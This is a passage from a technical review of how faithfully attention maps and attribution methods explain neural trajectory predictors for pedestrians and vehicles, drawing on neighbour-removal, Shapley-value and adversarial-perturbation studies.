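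Even with a sensible baseline, integrated gradients can highlight the wrong input. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests attribution methods on networks for molecules where the true cause of the output is known. In some cases, an atom outside the relevant group had a positive gradient because a tiny change to it spread from atom to atom until it reached the output. Trajectory predictors that pass information between neighbours over several layers might have the same problem. So when attention and integrated gradients disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

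### Two explanations of the same trajectory predictor

*SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) compares attention with integrated gradients in a predictor for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at German intersections. The predictor links every pair of agents within 20 metres of each other and computes an attention weight for each link. For integrated gradients, the paper uses a number attached to each link as the input instead of the agents' positions, which avoids putting neighbours on top of the target.

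They drew the results for four scenes. At one T-junction, the strongest link was between a cyclist and a car waiting behind to turn right. At an intersection with a give-way sign, the links among the stopped vehicle and the two others involved stood out. They report that attention gave "similar results", but illustrate the similarity without measuring it.

Some of the similarity may come from the design. Each link is labelled with one divided by the distance between the agents, and integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the change in this number. With a baseline of zero, a neighbour 2 metres away gets a factor of 0.5 and one 10 metres away gets 0.1, so the nearer neighbour gets five times the attribution if their average gradients are equal. The version with learned attention also uses this number to compute its attention scores. Both methods could therefore favour nearby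 agents even if the forecast depended on one further away.

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations*, went further with XHGP, a vehicle predictor that links lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. They compared its attention weights with GNNExplainer, a method that searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the forecast. For each scene, GNNExplainer learns a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every link. Leaving out similar terms for the features, it minimises

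$$L = d(\hat{p}_M, \hat{p}) + \alpha_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \alpha_2 H(M),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the forecasts with and without the mask. The second term penalises keeping many links, and the entropy $H$ discourages values in between 0 and 1. Unlike rollout, this method can explain each candidate path separately. At one T-junction, the pedestrians on the crossing mattered most for the path that turned right, and the surrounding cars became more important for the path that went straight.

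Carrasco Limeros and colleagues found that attention and GNNExplainer highlighted similar interactions in a city-centre scene. They then evaluated both methods across the data, counting an element as important if it scored at least 0.8 and a forecast as changed if it moved by at least 2 metres.

| Method | Forecast changed after removing the important elements | Forecast changed after keeping only the important elements | Share of elements not counted as important |
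|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Attention | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

A good explanation should score high in the first column and low in the second. Attention scored slightly higher than GNNExplainer in the first, but it also marked 36 percent of the elements as important, against 19 percent for GNNExplainer. Removing nearly twice as many elements will usually change the forecast more often. Comparing each method with the removal of the same number of random elements would show whether it identifies important elements better than chance.

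For both methods, the elements marked as important were not enough to reproduce the forecast to within 2 metres in at least 96 percent of scenes (second column). This is surprising for GNNExplainer, which searches for a sufficient set, but the cut-off may explain it. A lane with a mask value of 0.7 is still present during the search but absent from the test.

The table's definition of a changed forecast is also not certain. In a preprint with the same title, Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022) reported identical scores but defined an unchanged forecast as exactly equal to the original. Under that definition, the first column would be close to 1, because removing anything important would nearly always move a path by at least a few millimetres. The 2-metre definition is therefore probably correct.

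Two methods can perform similarly on a test and still highlight different inputs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) shows this with a network that plans delivery routes. Changing the highest-scoring input altered the network's decision about half the time, and three gradient-based methods were within 2 percentage points of one another on this measure, but they disagreed about which kind of input mattered. To measure agreement for XHGP, researchers would need to compare the two sets of scores directly, for example with a rank correlation in every scene, and check how well each set agrees with distance.

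Both predictors put some weight on objects that seem irrelevant. SCOUT linked moving agents to parked cars, and XHGP focused on vehicles and pedestrians at the side of the road. Their developers suggest that the networks use these objects to infer where the road ends, because SCOUT receives no map and XHGP receives only lane centre lines. This explanation is plausible and easy to test by retraining XHGP with road edges as input. If it is right, XHGP should put less weight on the roadside vehicles and pedestrians.

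### Features inside the scene encoding

In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) think attention maps offer only limited insight into trajectory predictors, because the interactions between features are too complex to understand from a map. They examine the encoded scene (the internal representation that a small version of Wayformer passes from its encoder to its decoder) rather than testing attention against another method.

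They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this representation using at most 128 of 49,152 units. The aim is for each unit to stand for one recognisable thing. To find out what a unit stands for, they looked at the scenes that activated it most. The scenes they show for unit 6958 are all left turns. When they increased its activation in random scenes, the predicted paths shifted strongly to the left and changed much more than when they altered other units.

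This is causal evidence, like moving CAR-Net's attention by hand, but it concerns the decoder. It shows that making this unit very active leads the decoder to predict a left turn, but not that the unit caused the left turns in ordinary forecasts. Setting the unit to zero in scenes where Wayformer predicts a left turn would test whether it did. The rewritten representation is also inexact, and using it shifted the forecasts by an average of 26 centimetres even with no unit changed.

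Identifying a unit that responds to left turns also doesn't show what in the scene activated it, which could be a bend in the lane, a gap in the oncoming traffic or the car's own past motion. Removing each of these from the input and measuring the change in the unit's activation would show which ones affect it. Neither the autoencoder nor an attention map shows this alone.

### Number sequences with a known rule

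Traffic data has no ground truth for which inputs a forecast needs, but number sequences can. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number depends on the two before it. Each sequence followed one of two rules, and the transformer had to infer which. One rule adds the last two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 127.

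The attention maps also showed weight on earlier numbers. In one transformer, a head attended to the number four places before the one being predicted, although the last three numbers were usually enough to identify and apply the rule. Chen and colleagues replaced that number with each possible value. Accuracy stayed between 91.6 and 99.6 percent across five transformers, so the number had some influence, but the correct prediction rarely depended on it.

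In another version, each step had a label identifying the rule. The researchers replaced all the numbers with random ones and checked whether the transformers still applied the rule to the last two. Four transformers did so every time. Of four others that had trained with some numbers hidden, two followed the rule in only 64 and 80 percent of cases, which suggests that they used earlier numbers. The attention maps had weight on earlier numbers in both groups, so the maps alone didn't show which transformers needed those numbers.

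Chen and colleagues did use attention to find candidates in some of their other tests, much as Kim and Canny had. They listed the positions with substantial weight, fed the transformer random numbers and worked out which formula matched its outputs. They also included the three most recent positions, whatever their weights, which reduces the risk of missing inputs that matter but receive little attention.

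Random inputs are harder to use with trajectories than with these sequences, where any number from 0 to 126 can appear anywhere. A path of random positions would have a pedestrian jumping across the street several times a second, and a predictor's response to that might be poor evidence of how it responds to someone walking.

### What masking can get wrong

Masking has a milder form of the same problem. When Kim and Canny set a region's pixels to zero, they put a black shape on the road, which the network had probably never encountered in training. The steering might change because of that shape and not because the masked car mattered. Removing an agent from a list of positions leaves no such shape, but it can still make the scene unrealistic. For example, if a car has stopped for a pedestrian, deleting the pedestrian leaves the car stopped for no apparent reason.

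An unchanged forecast can also mislead, because an input may have contributed to the original forecast even if removing it leaves the output the same. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines whether a network reaches the same output through the same internal features after part of the input is removed. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a car will slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. Without that vehicle, it might still predict slowing because of a red light it had previously made little use of.

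Kadem and Zheng warn that overlapping information can also hide an effect. When Carrasco Limeros and colleagues removed one lane segment from the route a car actually took, XHGP's forecasts hardly changed, but after they removed several, the forecasts switched to other plausible routes or showed the car slowing down. Shapley values account for this overlap by averaging an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, but computing them takes many more model runs.

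Masking tests also need a comparison. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that forecasts medical measurements and calls its attention weights faithful because setting the three highest weights to zero increased the mean squared error by 0.0417. The confidence interval is narrow (0.0415 to 0.0420), so the increase is real, and it shows that the forecasts use those three variables. Showing that attention ranked them correctly would also require knowing how much the error rises when three other variables are removed.

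Replacing part of a trajectory predictor's input can be more realistic than deleting it. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle in front of a car that XHGP had predicted would go straight. Most of the ten predicted paths then turned right, and the most probable one continued straight at a much lower speed. In another scene, they rerouted a bicycle across the car's path and removed the vehicle ahead. Seven of the ten predicted paths then slowed sharply, and three turned right.

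These edits show that XHGP can respond strongly to another road user, but they cover only a few hand-picked scenes. When Carrasco Limeros and colleagues hid all the other agents throughout the test data, the average error of the best of five paths rose only from 1.27 to 1.38 metres, whereas hiding all the lanes raised it to 2.72 metres. They think the other agents made so little difference because the data contain too few scenes in which interactions are crucial.

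## Do predictors use the neighbours they attend to?

Hiding every other agent from XHGP raised its average error by only about a tenth of a metre. The predictor may barely use neighbours, it may need them in only a few scenes, or they may improve some forecasts and worsen others so that the effects cancel. If a predictor doesn't use neighbours, an attention map over them does not explain its forecasts, even if the map looks sensible. Researchers have tried to determine whether predictors use neighbours by removing the neighbours, replacing them with noise, and letting the network switch off its own attention layer.

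### A rule that ignores everyone else

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared neural networks with a rule that needs no training. It takes a pedestrian's last observed step and repeats it:

$$\hat{p}_t = p_0 + t\,(p_0 - p_{-1}),$$

where $p_0$ is the latest position and $p_{-1}$ the one before. Someone who moved half a metre in the last 0.4 seconds will, according to this rule, be six metres further along the same line after twelve steps.

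On ETH-UCY, the rule had an ADE of 0.39 metres. The two best single-path networks scored 0.44 and 0.45, and only the second uses neighbours. Social GAN and SoPhie output many candidate paths, so Schöller and colleagues also gave the rule 20 guesses by randomly varying its direction. Its best guess had an ADE of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for Social GAN and 0.54 for SoPhie, whose attention to people and places was meant to make it interpretable.

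Schöller and colleagues then tested whether information about neighbours improves prediction. A simple feed-forward network had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.42 metres without any neighbours and 0.47 with the past positions of the twelve nearest. Even with those neighbours' true future positions, which no real predictor could have, its error was 0.44. RED, a recurrent network, showed the same pattern, with errors of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.44 metres. The researchers conclude that interactions are either too complex to predict or have little effect on the average path. Neither network had an attention layer, though. Both received the neighbours as a plain list of coordinates, so a better design might have used the same information more effectively.

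Vemula and colleagues credited their model's good forecasts at the hotel entrance to its attention to neighbours, but Schöller and colleagues' results also cast doubt on this explanation. Most people in the hotel scene walk at right angles to most people in the four training scenes. Using relative motion and randomly rotating the training paths cut the feed-forward network's error at the hotel from 1.59 to 0.30 metres, without any information about neighbours. Schöller and colleagues suspect that the networks given no information about neighbours did badly in the earlier comparison because they had learned the wrong direction of travel.

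### Training on noise and closing the gate

Boucaud, Aloise and Saunier (2021), in *Soft Attention*, tested attention over neighbours itself. They rebuilt three pedestrian predictors that compute the weights in different ways:

- VAIN bases each weight on the distance between learned summaries of two people's latest positions and velocities.
- Social-Ways uses three hand-chosen features: the distance between two people, the bearing angle and how close they will come to each other.
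- Social-BiGAT uses a graph attention network, which makes no assumption about what matters.

All three follow the general design described earlier, with separate modules for the target's own history and for attention over the neighbours.

The first experiment trained each model on invented neighbours. Each target had a random number of them, and each neighbour's path consisted of random points scattered over the scene. If the models needed real neighbours to forecast well, this should have raised their errors.

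The second experiment let each model shut down parts of itself. Boucaud and colleagues multiplied the attention module's output $A_i$ and the history module's output $T_i$ by learnable gates,

$$\tilde{A}_i = g_a A_i, \qquad \tilde{T}_i = g_\tau T_i, \qquad g_a, g_\tau \in \{0, 1\},$$

and added a penalty for open gates to the training loss:

$$L = \text{MSE} + \lambda\,\big[P(g_a \neq 0) + P(g_\tau \neq 0)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.005,$$

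where MSE is half the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions. During training they replaced each on/off gate with a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution the network could adjust, much as in Gumbel-softmax. They first trained each model normally with both gates fixed open, then released the gates and continued training.

The attention gate closed in every model, and the history gate stayed open. The table gives the average ADE in metres over the five ETH-UCY scenes.

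| Model | Real neighbours | Random neighbours | After the gate closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-BiGAT | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Social-Ways | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| VAIN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The constant-velocity rule scored 0.56 in the same tests, and a small network that received only the target's last position and speed scored 0.58. (The rule's 0.39 in the earlier study isn't comparable, partly because Schöller and colleagues also scored paths with as few as two future steps.)

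Boucaud and colleagues show that these models can reach the same average accuracy on ETH-UCY without real neighbours. They also conclude that the models ignore their attention mechanism, and they call this a proof, but the evidence that the normally trained models ignored their neighbours is weaker.

A model trained with noise in place of real neighbours learns to disregard them because they carry no information, but a copy trained on real neighbours may rely on them. Training on noise therefore does not show whether the second model uses its neighbours. The text researchers' test with equal weights has the same limit.

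The gate experiment starts from the normally trained model but then trains it further. If the decoder did not use the attention output, closing the gate alone would have left every forecast unchanged. The errors fell by 4 to 7 centimetres. Boucaud and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which is possible, but the attention output may also have been making the forecasts worse, which would mean that the models were using it. Training for equally long with the gates held open would have distinguished the two explanations. A simpler test would be to close the gate without further training and measure how far each predicted path moves.

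The closing of the gate is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the loss. An average error of 0.66 metres corresponds to a loss of at least 0.22 in square metres, and the penalty for an open gate would be about 2 percent of that. But Boucaud and colleagues rescaled all positions. If they also computed the loss in rescaled units, and one unit stood for 20 metres, the same forecasts could have a loss of only about 0.0005. Closing the gate would then reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty even if attention had been halving the errors. The fact that the errors did not rise after the gate closed is therefore stronger evidence than the closing itself.

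Average error can also hide rare interactions. Suppose that neighbours matter in 2 of every 100 forecasts, and that ignoring them adds a metre of error each time. The average rises by only 2 centimetres, which is about the size of the variation between training runs in this study. Yet a robot might most need to get those two forecasts right.

The rebuilt models also leave out the adversarial training used in the original Social-Ways and Social-BiGAT, in which a second network learns to tell predicted paths from real ones. Boucaud and colleagues dropped it to compare the attention mechanisms on equal terms, and because researchers usually report only the best of several guesses from adversarial models. But the second network might have penalised paths that run through other people, which would have encouraged the predictor to use its neighbours. The abstract refers to four models, while the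 tables contain three. A fourth, "Social-Soft", appears only in a plot of the gates, with no prediction errors reported.

Boucaud and colleagues acknowledge that most people in ETH-UCY walk nearly straight for the few seconds in question, so the models may have had little to gain from learning about interactions. They chose these recordings because the original claims about attention were based on them.

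### Removing neighbours from a trained model

Makansi and colleagues avoided the problems of retraining by removing neighbours from finished models. They measured each input's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Write $N$ for the set of $n$ inputs, which here are the target's past and each neighbour, and $v(S)$ for how well the model predicts when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

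$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

This is the average improvement from adding input $i$, over all the orders in which one could add the inputs.

The averaging in the Shapley value matters when neighbours carry the same information. Suppose a couple walks towards the target, and knowing about either person lowers the prediction error by 30 centimetres, while knowing about both lowers it no further. Removing one person from the full scene leaves the error unchanged, so each looks irrelevant. Each person's Shapley value is 15 centimetres, the average of a 30-centimetre gain when that person is added first and no gain when added second.

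Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target, and removed the target's past by replacing it with that of someone standing still. They then took the highest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene and averaged these values over the dataset to get what they call the social interaction score. Averaging over all neighbours instead would have diluted the effect when only one of them mattered.

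As a baseline, they also added a random agent, taken from another moment or scene, and computed its Shapley value. On ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the social interaction score was close to zero and almost the same as the random agent's value. This is striking because the score is the maximum over all real neighbours, so chance alone should make it higher than the value of a single random agent.

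The table shows how removing all neighbours at once changed the average error of the best path. The units differ between datasets, and between models for the drone data, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable. SportVU contains recordings of professional basketball games.

| Model | ETH-UCY | Stanford Drone | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |
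| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

Removing all neighbours made practically no difference on the pedestrian and driving data, but it raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36 percent on basketball. The design was the same in both cases, so it was evidently capable of using neighbours, and the difference came from the data. A basketball defender moves largely in response to an attacker and the ball, so a network that ignores them makes larger errors throughout training, whereas ignoring neighbours on a quiet pavement adds almost no error.

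The predictor's design still makes some difference to how much it uses neighbours when the data make them useful for prediction. Makansi and colleagues built Trajectron++Edge, a variant with a separate link to each neighbour instead of one link for all neighbours of the same type. In basketball, it relied on the other players more than the original did. On nuScenes, it nearly halved the error, from 0.49 to 0.26, but removing all neighbours left the error at 0.26. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than its treatment of neighbours, perhaps from the deeper network that encodes the target's history.

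Even in basketball, neighbours' influence on the forecast varies from moment to moment. In one example, the target's past accounted for nearly the whole forecast. Three players and the ball mattered more in another example, which showed a counter-attack. An attention map might therefore explain the second forecast but not the first, although the same network produced both.

Makansi and colleagues write that existing models are "unable" to use neighbours on the common benchmarks. This claim is somewhat too strong, because their method measures how much each neighbour contributes to the forecast's accuracy, not to the predicted path, and the path can change while the error stays the same. The social interaction score also keeps only the most helpful neighbour, so it can't detect neighbours who make the forecast worse.

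### Small changes that cause predicted collisions

Another test of whether a predictor takes account of other people is whether the paths it predicts avoid collisions. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, searched for small changes to one pedestrian's observed path that would lead a model to predict a collision. They allowed each position to change by up to 20 centimetres, roughly the error of software that locates people in camera images. They counted a collision when two predicted positions came within 20 centimetres of each other.

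| Model | Collisions before (%) | Collisions after (%) | Average change (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8 | 89.8 | 3.1 |
| Social Attention | 9.4 | 86.4 | 5.7 |
| Social GAN | 13.9 | 85.0 | 3.4 |
| Directional pooling | 7.3 | 88.0 | 4.2 |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3 | 59.1 | 11 |
| PECNet | 15.0 | 64.9 | 7.1 |

Vemula and colleagues published attention maps for the Social Attention model. The worst cases came from a deliberate search. Random noise raised the directional pooling model's collision rate only to 17.6 percent, even though its changes were much larger on average. The altered paths could be jerky, but the collision rate was still 62 to 72 percent after smoothing.

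Models with high collision rates may still take neighbours into account, and Saadatnejad and colleagues have some evidence that they do. In one scene, they searched for a collision on the assumption that the other people's predicted paths would stay fixed. The search failed because the model moved those paths out of the way when the first pedestrian's past changed. A model that treated each pedestrian separately could not have done this. In another scene, Social Attention and the directional pooling model adjusted their forecasts in a similar way, while Social LSTM didn't. These are single examples, but they suggest that some of the models respond to neighbours, but not enough to avoid them.

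Training on the altered paths made the directional pooling model more robust. Under a weaker attack, with changes of up to 3 centimetres, its collision rate fell from 37.3 to 14.7 percent. Its ADE on ordinary data rose from 0.57 to 0.60 metres, so the original model would look better by ADE alone, even though it produced more collisions under attack.

### Deleting the agents that should not matter

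In *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), five labellers watched each 20-second scene from the Waymo validation data and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's place. An agent counted as "causal" if at least one labeller marked it, because the main aim was to avoid deleting anyone who mattered. Even so, only 13 percent of agents qualified. They were 28 metres away on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

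Roelofs and colleagues then deleted the other 87 percent of agents and used several predictors, including Wayformer, to forecast the car's own path. If the labels were right, the car would have taken the same path without those agents, so the forecast shouldn't change either. The average error barely changed. It rose from 0.393 to 0.406 metres for Wayformer and from 0.376 to 0.395 metres for MultiPath++, another Waymo predictor.

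However, the error changed much more in individual scenes. It rose or fell by an average of 0.101 metres for Wayformer (26 percent of the original error) and 0.141 metres for MultiPath++ (38 percent). The deletions improved the forecast in 43 percent of MultiPath++'s scenes, so most of the effect cancelled out in the average. A small change in average error therefore doesn't show that neighbours are irrelevant. The comparisons of average error by Boucaud and colleagues and by Makansi and colleagues could hide similar effects in individual scenes.

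The predictors distinguished the two groups to some degree. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of agents from each group, Wayformer's error changed by an average of 0.122 metres for the agents that people had marked and 0.042 metres for the others. But there were so many unmarked agents that together they had almost as much influence as the marked ones.

A faithful attention map would have to show the influence of the unmarked agents, including parked cars and distant pedestrians that no driver would consider. A map that put all its weight on the marked agents would look better but explain less. In some of the examples that Roelofs and colleagues looked at, deleting the unmarked agents made the forecast turn right in the middle of a straight road, so the network may have been inferring where it could drive from the other vehicles. The SCOUT and XHGP papers had suggested something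 similar, but their predictors, unlike these, did not receive a detailed road map.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, raise two problems with this benchmark. First, the labellers marked only direct influences. In a queue of five cars, they would mark the car directly ahead of the target but not the one at the front, whose braking may eventually stop them all. Second, agents that have no effect individually may have one together. In a pedestrian simulation, removing more than two such people often changed the target's path. Some of the changed forecasts in the Waymo test may therefore have been correct.

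In a simulation, researchers can also rerun a scene without a particular person and measure exactly how far the target's true path moves. Rahimi and colleagues did this in scenes with 8 to 18 pedestrians and compared the result with how far the predicted path moved when they removed the same person from the input. Across six predictors, the two distances differed by 2 to 5 centimetres for people who had no real effect on the target and by 33 to 72 centimetres for people who did. They examined one predictor, AutoBots, more closely and found that its forecasts usually moved too little, especially when one person influenced the target through another.

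The results on simulated pedestrians suggest that predictors neglect neighbours who matter, while those on Waymo scenes suggest that they rely on neighbours who don't. The two results are compatible because the studies used different data and predictors, and removed different numbers of agents at a time. Rahimi and colleagues also have the better measure, because they compare paths with paths and know the true effect.

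### The same tests on newer models

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the Shapley analysis on five more recent vehicle predictors and tracked harmful neighbours as well as helpful ones. Including a helpful neighbour, or "super agent", raises the probability the model gives to the true path, while including a harmful one, or "confounding agent", lowers it. The table gives the average error in metres of the best path with all neighbours, with none, and with only the helpful ones.

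| Model | Data | All | None | Only helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 1.221 | 0.912 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 6 to 8 percent on nuScenes and by 24 to 28 percent on the Waymo data, so these predictors do use them. The larger effect on Waymo fits the view that the data matter most, since the makers of the Waymo dataset searched for interactive scenes. But the models also differ between the two datasets.

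Jost and colleagues emphasise that the effects of helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out. This describes the nuScenes models reasonably well, but not MTR and EDA, which did almost as well with all neighbours as with only the helpful ones. The last column may also overstate the harm done by harmful neighbours, because Jost and colleagues used the true future to decide which neighbours were helpful and then measured the error against that same future. If each neighbour shifted the forecast in an arbitrary direction, about half the shifts would be towards the true future by chance, and keeping only those neighbours would lower the error.

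Some of the nudges seem arbitrary. When Jost and colleagues ran one trained copy of QEANet five times with different random numbers, the results mostly agreed on which neighbours helped. But the results from five copies trained from different starting points agreed hardly more often than chance. An attention map might therefore be faithful to one copy and still show nothing about which road users matter in traffic. Engineers would have to check the map again after a routine retraining.

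For MTR, the agents that Roelofs and colleagues' labellers had marked were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, but they were influential. Removing them changed the error by an average of 62 percent, compared with 13 percent for the unmarked agents. Wayformer's figures in the earlier study were 31 and 26 percent, so MTR seems to separate the two groups much better, even if it doesn't always use the information well.

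Jost and colleagues also tried an information bottleneck that compresses each model's information about the neighbours, conditional on its information about the target. It lowered the errors of QEANet, MTR and EDA slightly, but raised BeTop's from 0.988 to 1.018 metres. QEANet improved about as much without any neighbours as with them, so better selection of neighbours can't have been the main reason. For MTR, separately trained copies still differed in which agents helped, and the number of marked agents that helped did not rise, so compressing the information evidently doesn't guarantee that the useful part is kept.

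Neighbours can matter for pedestrians too, so the near-zero effects on ETH-UCY don't hold for pedestrians in general. *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports results on JTA, a dataset of computer-generated crowds. A version that uses only the target's own path had an ADE of 1.35 and an FDE of 2.94, while one that also uses the other pedestrians had lower errors of 1.02 and 2.03. Because the two networks were trained separately, this comparison shows that information about neighbours was useful, but not which neighbours a given forecast depended on.

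### What this means for a map over neighbours

If removing all the neighbours doesn't change a forecast, an attention map over those neighbours cannot explain it. This probably applies to many of the forecasts behind published maps on ETH-UCY, where removing all neighbours leaves the average error almost unchanged.

An unchanged average can hide large changes in single scenes, so each forecast needs its own check. An engineer could remove every neighbour from the scene, run the same trained network again and measure the shift in the predicted path, $\Delta$. If the path moves by only 2 centimetres, the attention calculation had almost no effect on the forecast, even if it put 67 percent of its weight on an oncoming pedestrian.

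Removing all the neighbours from a scene can fail to show that a network uses them. The network might predict the same path whether the pavement is empty or has a slow walker on it, but a different path if that walker started to run. An engineer therefore also needs to change what the neighbours do before concluding that the network ignores them.

If the path does move, the map may still rank the neighbours wrongly, so the next step is to remove them one at a time and in small groups. Removing a neighbour also changes the softmax weights of those that remain. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, deleting the oncoming walker raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Part of any change in the path then comes from the remaining neighbours, whose weights have roughly tripled. A second run that sets the walker's value vector to zero but keeps the original weights would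 show how much of the change comes from the walker's own contribution to the sum.
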